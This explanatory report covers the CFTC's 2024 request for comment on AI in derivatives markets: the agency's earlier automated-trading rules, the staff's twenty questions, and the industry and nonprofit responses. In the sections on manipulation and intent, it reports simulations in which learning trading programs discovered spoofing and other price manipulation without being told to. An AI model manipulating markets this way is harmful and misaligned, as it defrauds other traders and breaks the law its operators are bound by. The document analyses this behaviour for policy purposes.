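# The CFTC's January 2024 request for comment on AI in derivatives markets

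## The CFTC and automated trading before 2024

On 25 January 2024, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a request for comment with twenty questions about the use of artificial intelligence in the markets the agency regulates. Four of its divisions and its Office of Technology Innovation issued the document, which proposed no rule. In its press release, the CFTC (2024) gave the public until 24 April to reply. The agency had spent much of the previous decade trying to write rules for automated trading and had withdrawn its main proposal, so staff had some reason to begin with questions.

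### The markets the CFTC oversees

The CFTC is a federal agency with seats for five commissioners, including a chairman. It regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A future, the oldest common kind, is a standard contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

Suppose a farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of wheat in September and fears that the price will fall before then. In May she tells her broker to sell one September wheat future at $6.00 a bushel. The broker, which US law calls a futures commission merchant, holds her money and sends her order to an exchange. The exchange sets the contract's standard terms, and its computers match her order with one from a flour mill that wants to fix its costs. A clearing house then becomes the buyer to the farmer and the seller to the mill, so neither has to worry about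 whether the other will pay.

The clearing house now bears that risk and manages it with margin, a deposit that both sides post through their brokers. If wheat rises to $6.40 the next day, the farmer's contract loses 40 cents on each of 5,000 bushels, and the clearing house collects $2,000 from her side and pays it to the mill's side. (Her crop is worth about $2,000 more, so the hedge leaves her about even.) If she cannot pay, her broker must. If the broker fails too, the clearing house closes the position and draws on the deposit. Setting the deposit therefore requires an estimate of how far the price could move before the position is closed. A model that underestimates this move leaves the clearing house short of money when a broker fails.

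Swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, have their own market makers, called swap dealers, and their own trading venues, called swap execution facilities. In its request, the CFTC (2024) grouped these with exchanges, clearing houses, fund operators and introducing brokers (firms that pass customers' orders on to a futures commission merchant) as "CFTC-regulated entities". Self-regulatory organizations, meaning the exchanges and an industry body called the National Futures Association, do much of the daily policing. They enforce rules on their own members under the CFTC's supervision. Many firms that trade only their own money have never had to register with the CFTC, and the fight over automated trading centered on that gap.

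### Requests, rules and advisories

The agency speaks through several kinds of document, and they differ a great deal in legal weight.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comment (as in January 2024) | Staff, without a vote of the commissioners | Nobody; firms need not even reply |
| Proposed rule | The Commission, by majority vote, with a period for public comment | Nobody, unless the Commission later adopts it |
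| Final rule | The Commission, by majority vote, after considering the comments | Everyone the rule covers, on pain of enforcement |
| Staff advisory | One or more staff divisions | Nobody by its own force; the laws and rules it recalls bind as before |

Staff documents are routine. Behnam (2024), in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section*, counted three advisories and more than a dozen staff letters in 2023 alone. A request for comment is also several steps short of a rule. Even if the 2024 responses had persuaded everyone at the agency that AI needed new binding requirements, the commissioners would still have had to vote on a proposed text, take comments on it, and vote again. Regulation Automated Trading was proposed and opened for comment but was dropped before the final vote.

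### Regulation Automated Trading

For most of the history of US futures markets, traders stood in pits and shouted their orders. Clerks stamped the time to the nearest minute, and the rules required certain orders to be written in non-erasable ink. The exchange CME launched its electronic platform, Globex, in 1992. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), over 95 percent of on-exchange futures trading took place on electronic platforms by October 2014. Over roughly the two years to that date, automated trading systems were on at least one side of over 60 percent of futures volume. The share was almost 80 percent in currency futures and at least 38 percent even in agricultural products.

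Those figures measure different things. A person who clicks a mouse to buy a future is trading electronically, but trading is automated when a program determines when to buy. Regulators worried mainly about automated trading. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, the prices of many US shares and stock-index futures collapsed and recovered very quickly. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that an automated program executing a large sell order could set off extreme price moves, especially if it did not take price into account. Two years later a coding error cost Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, more than $460 million. In 2013 the CFTC published a long paper asking for views. In November 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, and the text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's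 official journal, on 17 December.

The proposal would have required trading firms, brokers and exchanges each to check orders before they reached the market. It would also have set standards for testing and monitoring algorithms. Firms that traded their own money by algorithm and had direct electronic access to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC and keep their source code in a repository the agency could inspect. The industry objected most strongly to the source code requirement.

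All of this required a definition of automated trading. The Futures Industry Association (FIA) and CME told the CFTC in 2013 that the meaning was self-evident and needed no regulatory definition, but the agency later wrote one. It classed trading as "Algorithmic Trading" if a computer decided anything about an order, such as its timing, price, quantity or venue, and the order then went to an exchange electronically. The definition excluded only orders for which a person entered every parameter, leaving the computer no further discretion.

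That wording led to two disputes. The first was over systems that only route orders to trading venues. The CFTC included them because the faulty software at Knight Capital had been a router, whereas European law and the US brokerage industry's self-regulator both excluded them. The second was harder to resolve. The definition covered traders who chose the price and quantity but let a program split the order into pieces, yet it left out those who followed a program's signal to buy and keyed in every field by hand, even though the computer had made the more important decision. The agency recognized this and asked whether to extend the definition to such orders, which would have brought in many people who considered themselves manual traders. Even without that change, the law firm Katten's *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders* said the definition would probably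 cover some ordinary electronic order-entry systems.

The agency received 54 comment letters, held a public roundtable in June 2016, and received 19 more. It then partly retreated. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a supplement to the first proposal, cut the three levels of control to two and replaced annual compliance reports with a certification. It also added a trading-volume test that would have left about 120 firms under the main requirements, where some commenters had feared thousands. Skadden (2016), another law firm, pointed out that the supplement kept the definition of algorithmic trading and added a second term, "Electronic Trading", for any order that reached an exchange electronically. Pre-trade controls would apply to both. This was a sensible way around the problem, since the controls no longer depended on who or what had made the decision. But the old definition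 still determined which firms had to register, and the Commission could still have obtained source code without a subpoena.

### The Electronic Trading Risk Principles

The proposal then remained pending for more than three years. In June 2020, under a new chairman, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority also specifically rejected registering additional classes of trader, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing particular risk controls. Tarbert argued that the proposal had assumed automated trading to be inherently riskier than other trading, and that it would have locked in a 2015 list of controls while markets changed. The first criticism fits the 2015 version better than the 2016 one, which had extended the controls to all electronic orders. The second is stronger and applies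 to any rule that names particular technical safeguards.

Rostin Behnam, then a commissioner, dissented. He accepted that market participants had raised valid concerns but did not think these justified discarding everything else. His best recent example was the Eurodollar futures market, where trading activity reportedly generated ten times as much data in the autumn of 2019. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought the exchange had acted properly but that a CFTC rule could have prevented the episode. His opponents could fairly have cited the same facts as evidence that exchanges can handle such problems themselves.

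On the day of the withdrawal the commissioners also proposed a replacement, by a vote of 4–1. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) credits extensive discussions with the association's members and other market participants as the basis for it. The final vote came on 8 December 2020, again 4–1, with Behnam dissenting, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) recorded. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) contains three requirements, all of them addressed to exchanges:

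- An exchange must have rules for its participants to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading.
- It must subject every electronic order to pre-trade risk controls.
- It must promptly notify CFTC staff of any significant disruption.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose. "Electronic trading" covers both manual and automated orders, so the CFTC dropped the definition that had caused so much trouble. The rule text does not define "market disruption" or "electronic trading" either. The CFTC explained both terms in its commentary and said that fixed definitions would stop the principles from evolving with the market.

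The rule probably changed little at first. The agency believed that exchanges were already dealing with "most, if not all" of the risks. The exchange groups CME and ICE called the principles redundant, and so did Better Markets, a public-interest group that disagreed with them about nearly everything else in the rule. Behnam had complained at the proposal stage that the principles ran to three sentences and gave the Commission complete freedom to decide later what they meant. When critics doubted that the agency could enforce such broad language, it cited its 2019 case against the Options Clearing Corporation, a clearing house that had failed to set margin policies covering the relevant risks. The case is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the order also relied on detailed regulations about margin and credit exposure.

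The Commission had some evidence for its relaxed view. A 2019 staff study found that automated trading had grown steadily with no general link to daily volatility, and that in some markets more automation accompanied lower volatility. But a daily measure can miss a crash that reverses within minutes, the kind of event that had prompted the Commission's work on automated trading.

As of 2021, running algorithms on a US futures exchange did not by itself require a firm trading its own money to register with the CFTC. The firm was still subject to the exchange's rules, its broker's risk limits, and the general bans on manipulation and on disruptive practices such as spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled).

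### How the request came about

The CFTC's work on AI specifically began with education. LabCFTC, its financial-technology office, published *A Primer on Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets* in October 2019. Staff cited the primer in 2024 on the use of AI for market surveillance, anti-money-laundering checks and regulatory reporting.

The Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the commissioners, had responsible AI on its agenda in March 2023 and returned to it in July. Cosgrove (2023), in *TAC committee looks at AI accountability and regulatory principles, DeFi governance*, reported that in July the committee discussed how responsible use of AI could be mandated in financial services. Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero told the members that the agency had to keep pace with the technology.

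On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It encouraged federal agencies to consider using their "full range of authorities" to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. CFTC staff later used the order's definition of AI, and they wrote in the request that they were prompted "in part" by White House guidance, particularly this order.

On 16 November, Behnam (2023), by then chairman, said in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference* that staff would soon announce an internal task force on AI in derivatives markets, as a result of work already under way and in response to the risks the order described. He expected the task force to issue a request for comment in the new year on how firms used AI in areas such as trading, risk management and cybersecurity, with attention to safety, bias and customer protection.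 His priorities for the agency's AI work as a whole were to promote responsible innovation, understand how AI affected markets and the public, and spot trends. He also promised to act only after gathering data and consulting the industry, a cautious position given that he had twice dissented because he thought the agency was doing too little about automated trading.

By then the agency was also using AI itself. That summer its data staff and contractors had built a model that found errors in exchange-reported data which earlier checks had missed, and Behnam hoped to add AI to the algorithms that already helped investigators find spoofing. In the CFTC press release announcing the request, Behnam said it would help the agency understand how firms used AI and what risks followed, align its supervision, and judge whether it needed new regulation or guidance. He added that the answers would also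 help the agency choose its own AI projects. In a speech the next day he credited the "new AI Task Force" with the document, although the press release had named only the divisions and the technology office.

Commissioner Kristin Johnson, a former academic who had written on AI and finance, sounded more ready to act. Johnson (2024), in *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI*, said the comments would let the Commission evaluate the need for formal guidance "and possibly rulemakings", and that regulators "cannot stand still". She thought new models of governance, with human oversight of AI systems, would probably be necessary. The request included questions from her office about bias, outside vendors, manipulation and the use of AI to set margin. One of her office's questions, about what criteria should separate AI from other forms of automated trading, reopened a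 problem that the Commission had dropped in 2020.

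## The twenty questions of January 2024

The CFTC's request is twelve pages long. Questions 1 to 8 concern the uses of AI and Questions 9 to 20 the risks. Most of the twenty contain several questions, which brings the total to over a hundred, about a third of them in Question 2. The introduction to the risk questions mentions only "9 through 18", and Johnson thanked staff for adding a question on competition, which became Question 19, so staff probably wrote the last two late.

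Staff wanted to hear from CFTC-regulated entities and from "other persons" active in the agency's markets, including trading firms that had never had to register. Youngman and Holtan (2024), in *CFTC Seeks Comments on Use of AI in Derivatives Markets*, added that ordinary companies could also comment because AI would affect them, including those that use swaps to limit the interest they pay on a loan.

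### Where AI begins

Staff took their definition of AI from the October 2023 executive order, which describes it as "a machine-based system" that, given objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

Read literally, the definition of AI that staff quoted covers a simple program that sells one wheat future if the price falls to $5.80. The program runs on a machine, a person chose its objective, and its decision affects a real market, but few people would call it AI. Staff left out the definition's second sentence, which appears in both the order and the statute from which the order copied it, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Under that sentence, AI systems perceive their environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.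 The wheat program builds no model, so the full definition would probably exclude it. But even the full definition could cover a program that re-estimates volatility every night from recent prices, which is routine statistics.

Staff conceded that it "may be difficult to draw a precise boundary between algorithms and AI" and invited comments on similar technologies outside their definition of AI. In Question 1, they asked whether the definition suited derivatives markets, and whether guidance or rules would need a broader or narrower one. They also asked whether firms distinguished AI from other automated trading, and by what criteria.

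One possible criterion is the same statute's definition of machine learning as the ability to improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed". That test depends on how a program acquired its rules, whereas the CFTC's abandoned definition of algorithmic trading depended on what the computer decided. Under the statute's test, two programs could send identical orders to an exchange and face different regulation because one had learned its strategy and a person had written the other's. That would be hard to defend if the aim is to protect the market from bad orders. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now lists the executive order as defunct, but the definition remains in the statute.

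### What firms do with AI

CFTC staff had little recent information about AI in trading. One of the few figures in their request is a 2017 estimate from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that "pure" AI and machine-learning traders managed about $10 billion. Question 2 therefore covers eight activities, starting with trading.

Staff asked how much autonomy firms gave AI to find and place trades, with or without human supervision. A model might suggest a trade to a person, prepare an order for approval, or send the order itself, and these arrangements need quite different controls. Staff also asked how AI differed from traditional trading algorithms, how often firms updated AI strategies, and how they measured success. The frequency of updates matters for testing because, if a model retrains every week, a broker may learn little from a January test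 about the model trading in March.

On risk management, staff asked whether firms used AI to monitor margin, capital, credit and position limits (caps on how many contracts a trader may hold), and whether AI helped to enforce those limits. A monitoring model might warn a broker that a customer has taken on too much risk, and someone can check the warning. An enforcement model might block the customer's next order or demand more margin at once. If it does so by mistake in a falling market, the customer may lose a hedge when it is most useful.

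The other six activities are closer to office work:

- **Data processing.** Staff asked whether AI analysis informed human action or replaced it, and how firms found and corrected errors.
- **Compliance.** This covers identity checks, reporting to regulators, and surveillance for abuses such as wash trades, in which a trader in effect trades with himself.
- **Books and records.** AI might search trade histories and recordings for risks or gaps.
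- **Systems development.** Staff asked whether programmers used AI to write and test internal software.
- **Cybersecurity.** AI might look for weaknesses in a firm's own systems or in those of its vendors.
- **Customer interactions.** Staff wanted to know whether firms told customers when AI had written an answer, and whether a customer could leave a chatbot for a human.

Questions 3, 4, 5 and 8 concern future uses, differences by location, obstacles to adoption, and anything staff had missed. Staff listed a lack of regulatory clarity among the obstacles, which allowed firms to say that the agency's own rules were hindering adoption.

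### Governance and explainability

Before discussing the risks, CFTC staff conceded that many were not unique to AI. They wrote that AI changes how a firm conducts an activity but not the activity itself, a point they credited to the federal banking regulators. Firms could have used this point to argue for technology-neutral regulation, which governs an activity regardless of the tools used. But staff also thought the complexity and autonomy of some AI made risks harder to identify and manage. WilmerHale's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment on Uses of AI* (2024) observed that many of the questions concerned supervising and controlling AI decisions rather than whether the technology complied with existing rules.

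Staff asked about governance in two questions. In Question 7, one of the questions on uses of AI, they asked how firms kept track of the AI they and their vendors ran, who was accountable for it, and whether anyone audited it for accuracy and safety. In Question 9, one of the questions on risks, they asked whether firms had changed their structures because of AI, for example by making senior managers responsible for its development, testing, deployment, monitoring and controls.

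That list comes almost word for word from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of market regulators. As Johnson noted in her statement, IOSCO had recommended that regulators consider requiring firms to designate such managers. CFTC staff only asked whether firms had done so. The staff also left out IOSCO's advice that a suitably senior person approve a model's first use and substantial updates, which would have been a useful addition to the question about how often models change.

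Staff also asked whether firms appointed a human to be "in the loop" to prevent cascading failures. They did not say whether they meant a person who approves every decision or one who watches the system and can switch it off. Only the second is realistic in fast markets. Michael Coscia, a futures trader later convicted of spoofing, for example, used programs that completed a round of buying and selling in about two-thirds of a second.

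Staff named a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, as a possible guide for firms. NIST describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as voluntary and "non-sector specific", so a broker must work out for itself how to apply it to, say, a margin model. The framework is now under revision. A White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which is more relevant to Question 15, on bias, than to trading controls.

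Outside vendors come up in nine of the twenty questions. A firm that buys a model may be unable to inspect or change it, and in Question 6 staff asked about the difficulty of managing, updating or "deconstructing" a vendor's decisions. IOSCO's answer, which Johnson also quoted, was that compliance staff should be able to understand and challenge any algorithm the firm uses, and that contracts should set performance targets and remedies. Staff went a little further in Question 18, asking what disclosures "should be required" about vendors, which assumes that some should be. WilmerHale's summary softened this to *whether* disclosures should be required.

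Question 11 is about explainability, or how well people can explain why a model produced a given output. Staff asked where a lack of explainability caused the most concern and whether using models bought from other companies made the problem worse. They then raised the case of a firm whose model sets obligations for others, such as margin.

Suppose the clearing house in the earlier wheat example uses a machine-learning model, which overnight raises the deposit on the farmer's contract from, say, $2,000 to $3,000. Her broker must quickly collect another $1,000 from her or close her hedge. If nobody at the clearing house can explain why the model raised the deposit, the problem is explainability. If they know the reason but don't tell the broker, the problem is transparency, which CFTC staff asked about separately. A clearing house could keep an ordinary formula secret too, but if it published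 the formula, the broker could work out in advance how a rise in volatility would affect the farmer. Publishing the code of a complex model might not help the broker much.

Staff had a similar concern about self-regulatory organizations that use AI in investigations. An exchange that wants to fine a member needs evidence the member can examine and dispute, and a high score from a model nobody can explain would be poor evidence.

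### Manipulation and fraud

Question 13 is about both how people may use AI to manipulate markets or deceive customers and how exchanges and regulators may use it to catch them. The word "fraud" also covers schemes whose promoters only claim to have AI.

Staff listed spoofing, a form of market manipulation, first among the abuses that surveillance should catch. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders waiting at each price. In the invented book below, each contract covers 5,000 bushels of wheat. A trader who wants to buy ten contracts cheaply places a real order to buy ten at $5.99, then places orders to sell 500 that he does not want anyone to accept.

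| Price per bushel | Contracts waiting before | Contracts waiting after |
|---|---|---|
| $6.02 | 50 to sell | 250 to sell |
| $6.01 | 40 to sell | 340 to sell |
| $6.00 | 45 to buy | 45 to buy |
| $5.99 | 50 to buy | 60 to buy |

Sellers now seem to outnumber buyers by more than five to one. Other traders, or their programs, predict that the price will fall, so they withdraw their bids and sell at $5.99. The spoofer gets his ten contracts and immediately cancels the 500. If he then runs the trick in reverse and sells at $6.01, he makes two cents on 50,000 bushels, or $1,000. His main risk is that someone fills the large orders before he can cancel them.

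Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, the trader must have acted with intent, so accidents, negligence and even recklessness fall outside the ban. The agency need not show that the trader meant to manipulate the price, and a single instance can violate the ban. Canceling an order in good faith remains legal.

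Whether an order is spoofing depends on the trader's intent when placing it. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, contrasted spoofing with a "fill-or-kill" order, which the exchange cancels if nobody can fill it at once. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will trade, while Coscia wanted his large orders not to trade. He had asked a programmer for software that would act "like a decoy", and it canceled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when another trader had filled part of them, or when his small orders had gone through. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders and 0.08 percent of his large ones. He made $1.4 million in about ten weeks and received a three-year prison sentence. The court also upheld his conviction for fraud. In a later case, it rejected the defense that spoofing merely misrepresents a negotiating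 position, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

Coscia had to tell his programmer what he wanted, but a learning program may arrive at the same strategy without being told. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers told a trading program only to maximize profit. It discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested a different kind of manipulation. In their simulated market, large orders moved the price less per contract than small ones, so a trader could profit by buying in many small pieces and selling in a few big ones. Their program learned to exploit this without knowing how prices responded to trades. It succeeded at moderate volatility and failed when prices were very noisy. The researchers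 had built the opportunity into the market, so the result does not show how often it arises in real markets. The strategy relies on executed trades rather than canceled orders, so the spoofing ban would not catch it.

CFTC staff did not directly ask whether an AI could learn to manipulate a market without a human intending it. They referred to "bad actors" and asked firms how they kept AI out of "schemes designed to manipulate the market", and both phrases suggest a human schemer. Yet, as Tsaknaki and colleagues recount, the researcher Takanobu Mizuta had shown in 2020 that an algorithm could find a pump-and-dump strategy through trial and error in an artificial market. Staff did ask whether AI might impede enforcement of the manipulation rules, so commenters could still raise the question of whose intent counts when a model trades.

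Staff also asked firms to describe their efforts to use AI to detect manipulation and fraud. Coscia's trial gives an idea of what such a system has to look for. His lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so a model that flagged frequent cancellation would flag much of the market. An exchange official testified that Coscia stood out because he used two sizes of order and canceled them at very different rates. The CFTC had some experience with this kind of work, and Johnson said data analysis was producing a growing share of its enforcement cases.

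Detecting schemes that merely claim to use AI does not require such sophisticated methods. On the day of the request, the agency's customer education office published an advisory titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*, according to the law firm Sidley (2024). It warned of promoters who promised high or guaranteed returns from automated trading. Its main example, summarized in *CFTC seeks input on AI uses and risks for regulated derivatives markets* (Cosgrove, 2024), was Mirror Trading International. Cornelius Steynberg, who ran the scheme from South Africa, told customers that for as little as $100 in bitcoin they could join a fund whose trading "bot" guaranteed at least 10 percent a month. At that rate, $100 becomes about $314 in a year. The fund was a Ponzi scheme, and Steynberg took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people.

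This was fraud under existing law whether or not a bot existed, and the advisory recommended the ordinary precautions of researching the company, checking the age of its website and getting a second opinion. These checks may fail when criminals actually use AI. In a later advisory, the CFTC (2025) warned of fake identity documents, live video chats and trading websites made with generative AI.

### Risks to the market as a whole

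Most of the remaining risk questions concern harm to a single firm or its customers. Staff asked about AI as a cybersecurity weakness (10), the quality of training data (12), discrimination and bias (15), and privacy (17). Question 16, on whether AI might put a firm's interests ahead of its customers', drew on a 2023 SEC proposal that would have made securities firms eliminate or neutralize such conflicts. Staff also raised the possibility that economies of scale would give large firms an advantage (19) and asked for any other risks (20).

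None of the twenty questions is devoted to systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the financial system, and the word "systemic" does not appear in the document. Staff raised the subject only within other questions. In Question 2(c) they asked whether programmers were taking steps against "harmful AI to AI interactions". In Question 9 they mentioned cascading failures, but only in connection with human oversight. In Question 14 they asked whether a few companies supply most AI components, and whether reliance on the same cloud providers also concentrates AI services. If several brokers ran their risk models on one cloud, for example, a single outage could stop all of them.

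In a passage before the risk questions, staff also warned that AI in trading might contribute to "market disruptions". In a footnote to that passage, they cited the Financial Stability Board on what could happen if many firms developed their strategies with AI. This was the closest staff came to addressing herding, the tendency of traders with similar models to make the same decision at once.

This gap is surprising because Behnam had spoken of risks to "the larger financial system" in the CFTC's press release. Johnson did mention systemic risk, saying that the Market Risk Advisory Committee, which she sponsored, expected to make recommendations on it. Staff may have chosen to leave the subject to the committee. A single firm could not have answered such a question well, because it can describe its own models and suppliers but usually cannot tell whether its competitors' models would sell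 at the same time. Exchanges and clearing houses see the orders or positions of many firms at once, and staff could have asked them to look for such patterns.

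## What the commenters argued in spring 2024

The CFTC's public file on the request (CFTC, 2024) has 26 entries, fewer than half the number of letters the agency received on its first proposal for automated trading. Exchanges, trade associations, brokers and software vendors wrote in, along with a few nonprofit groups that wanted tougher oversight. The count understates the industry's participation because four of its largest organizations signed a single letter.

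### Old rules or new ones

In a joint letter, FIA, its Principal Traders Group (firms that trade their own money), CME and the exchange group ICE asked the CFTC to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. If a broker uses AI to manage its records, for instance, they said the agency should check whether its recordkeeping rules need updating. The CFTC had to remove references to microfiche from those rules in 2017, long after firms had stopped using it, and the four groups expected any rule about AI to become just as outdated.

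SIFMA (2024), in *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argued on behalf of banks, brokers and asset managers that most of the risks are familiar and that existing rules cover a firm's conduct whatever tools it uses. It also argued that if every AI application had to pass an expensive review, firms would waste effort on harmless ones and only the largest firms could afford AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted regulators to act only where they had identified a gap, and the retail broker Robinhood told the CFTC that it saw "no convincing evidence" of a material gap.

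In its letter, Better Markets asked the CFTC to require firms to test AI before launch, keep evaluating and monitoring it afterwards, and notify regulators and clients when something went wrong. It thought disclosing risks would do little for customers who could not judge the technology. It also asked for heavier penalties and a bigger budget for regulators, noting that JPMorgan alone reportedly spent $15 billion on technology and data in 2023. But it did not say what the tests should contain or which firms should have to run them, so the letter was of limited use to staff.

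The industry's best evidence was the CFTC's proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The joint letter's signatories recalled how much effort the agency had put into defining automated trading before it abandoned the proposal. MFA's *Request for Comment on the Use of AI in CFTC-Regulated Markets* (2024) made the same point on behalf of hedge funds and other fund managers.

The history only partly supports them. The definition did fail, but by 2016 the agency had found a way to propose pre-trade controls for every electronic order without deciding which orders were automated, and its 2020 principles took the same approach. A testing rule could too, by requiring a test for any program that sends orders to an exchange, whether the program learned its strategy or a person wrote it. As MFA stressed, the commissioners also rejected detailed, prescriptive requirements in general, but that was a policy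 choice made by a vote of three to two, and another majority could choose differently. The episode is good evidence against rules that depend on a definition of AI, but weak evidence against new duties in general.

MFA's second example is even weaker. The CFTC's recordkeeping rule once referred to an "optical disk", which the agency changed to "electronic storage media" in 1999 and "electronic regulatory records" in 2017. Amending a rule twice in eighteen years seems a tolerable consequence of naming a technology in it.

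Technology-neutral rules can also go out of date, though less visibly. Some rest on the assumption that somebody intends each order, or that the system a firm audited in January is still the one it runs in June. AI can make those assumptions false while the wording of the rule stays the same.

### Where to draw the line around AI

Better Markets strongly supported the executive order's definition of AI because it was broad enough to cover future systems. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a global association of exchanges and clearing houses, wrote that algorithmic trading is AI under that definition (WFE 2024).

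This is true of the one sentence that CFTC staff had quoted. But WFE also quoted most of the second sentence, which probably excludes programs that build no model. It then described trading algorithms as following "predefined rules".

Several firms wanted a narrower definition of AI. Cboe, another exchange group, warned the CFTC that a broad definition would impose wide-reaching compliance duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce saw problems with both broad and narrow definitions, and said a narrow one would soon become obsolete. SIFMA preferred a definition from a standards body and offered NIST's as an example. NIST's wording is almost the same as the executive order's, so adopting it would change little.

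Commenters who agreed on little else drew a more useful line between AI and ordinary trading algorithms. In its *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a Minneapolis nonprofit, proposed using autonomy to distinguish them. A person has to revise an ordinary algorithm when it stops working, whereas an AI model may revise itself. IATP cited Goldman Sachs, which withdrew its commodity recommendations in 2019. Its algorithms could not have foreseen that African swine fever in China would push lean hog futures up by 50 percent. An AI model might in theory learn to handle such events without help, but IATP doubted that it could keep up as climate change made them more common.

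In its letter to the CFTC, the nonprofit Public Citizen called an algorithm a recipe and said that AI changes the recipe. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that also runs a futures exchange, made a similar point from its experience with vendors. It said that strange results from ordinary software usually come from strange data, but that with AI, new data can change how the system processes all later data.

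Knowing whether a program rewrites itself helps little in deciding which orders need controls, but it helps more in deciding how often a firm should test the program.

### Explanation and repeatability

Public Citizen made the most concrete demand about explainability. It said firms that trade with AI should be able to explain how the data they enter leads to the trades that result, and to reproduce those trades: "with the same inputs, the outputs must be identical."

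Repeatability is easier to check than explainability, but a model can have either one without the other. A clearing house could run its margin model twice on the same data, get a required deposit of $3,000 both times, and still not know why the model produced that figure. Conversely, some ordinary risk models simulate thousands of random price paths, so their results vary slightly from run to run even though the staff understand every step.

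Repeatability helps people find an explanation. If the clearing house can reproduce the $3,000, it can rerun the model with the previous day's volatility and everything else unchanged. A result near $2,000 would suggest that volatility had caused the increase. To do this months later, for an investigation, the clearing house must have kept the exact version of the model, its data and any random numbers it used. A rule requiring firms to keep these would be narrower than Public Citizen's demand and much easier to enforce.

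Public Citizen's main example of poor oversight was the London Whale, a huge losing trade that JPMorgan's London office built up without AI. Senior managers first dismissed it as a "tempest in a teapot" and took months to understand it. Public Citizen reasoned that a model nobody can interpret would make such a case worse, and that an outside regulator would be even less likely to understand it than the bank's own management. The industry could reply that people can make opaque trades without AI.

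WFE accepted that financial institutions must be able to explain their models' outputs. It thought that most could, because older methods such as decision trees and linear regression are fairly easy to interpret, but it saw a problem with vendors that refuse to reveal how a model works because the design is their property. The commenters had very different remedies for this:

- Coinbase recommended contracts that give the buyer regular audits and access to data after an incident. It opposed making firms disclose their use of AI unprompted.
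- IATP thought disclosure by the buyer would be of little use in a crisis unless the vendors themselves had to register with the CFTC and reveal their methods.
- S&P Global Commodity Insights, which publishes commodity prices, asked the CFTC for a "safe harbor", meaning protection from liability when the fault lies in another company's language model and the firm building on it could not have controlled it.

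The safe harbor is the hardest of these to defend. It would remove much of a firm's reason to choose its vendor carefully, and a customer who lost money might have no claim against the firm or the vendor. A 2023 ransomware attack supports Public Citizen's argument for more oversight. It hit Ion Markets, a vendor the CFTC did not directly supervise, and interrupted the agency's own weekly reports on traders' positions.

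### Intent when a model trades

IATP expected AI to increase manipulation because the authorities would find it harder to prove intent. It noted that the spoofing ban does not cover even reckless trading, and it cited a 2019 case, which ended in a mistrial, over trading software that a client had used to spoof. The defense argued that the program had merely malfunctioned when it interacted with the exchange's risk controls.

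If a model learns to spoof without being told to, there is no incriminating instruction like the one Coscia gave his programmer. WFE argued that market abuse remains a concern "irrespective of the tools employed" and that firms are as responsible as before. This is a reasonable policy position, but it does not establish intent where no such instruction exists.

CFTC Rule 180.1 fills part of the gap. It bans manipulative and deceptive schemes, whether intentional or reckless. If a firm left a program running after its own tests showed the program placing and canceling large orders in Coscia's pattern, the agency would have a plausible case. A firm whose model first learned the strategy on the day of the trades would have a better defense. The agency would also need to show deception or manipulation, which is harder for strategies that use only real trades, like the one Tsaknaki and colleagues'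 program learned.

Rule 2-9 of the National Futures Association, which MFA cited, also requires members to "diligently supervise" their employees and agents in all their derivatives business. Somebody at the firm chose the model and switched it on, so a regulator could penalize poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to spoof. But the rule applies only to the association's members, such as brokers and fund operators. Many firms that trade their own money by algorithm have never had to register or join, so the exchanges' rules matter more for them. IATP was therefore right about the spoofing ban but too pessimistic about the law as a whole, except perhaps for the firms at the center of the fight over Regulation Automated Trading.

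IATP had a related complaint about the timing of audits. CFTC rules require swap dealers and futures commission merchants to audit their automated trading and risk systems once a year, but a learning model may change every day. Firms can monitor their models between audits. Theta Lake (2024), which sells software for screening traders' communications, said it monitors its models for unexpected changes after release and retrains them. But such monitoring is voluntary, and a firm can meet the annual requirement with a report on a model it has since replaced.

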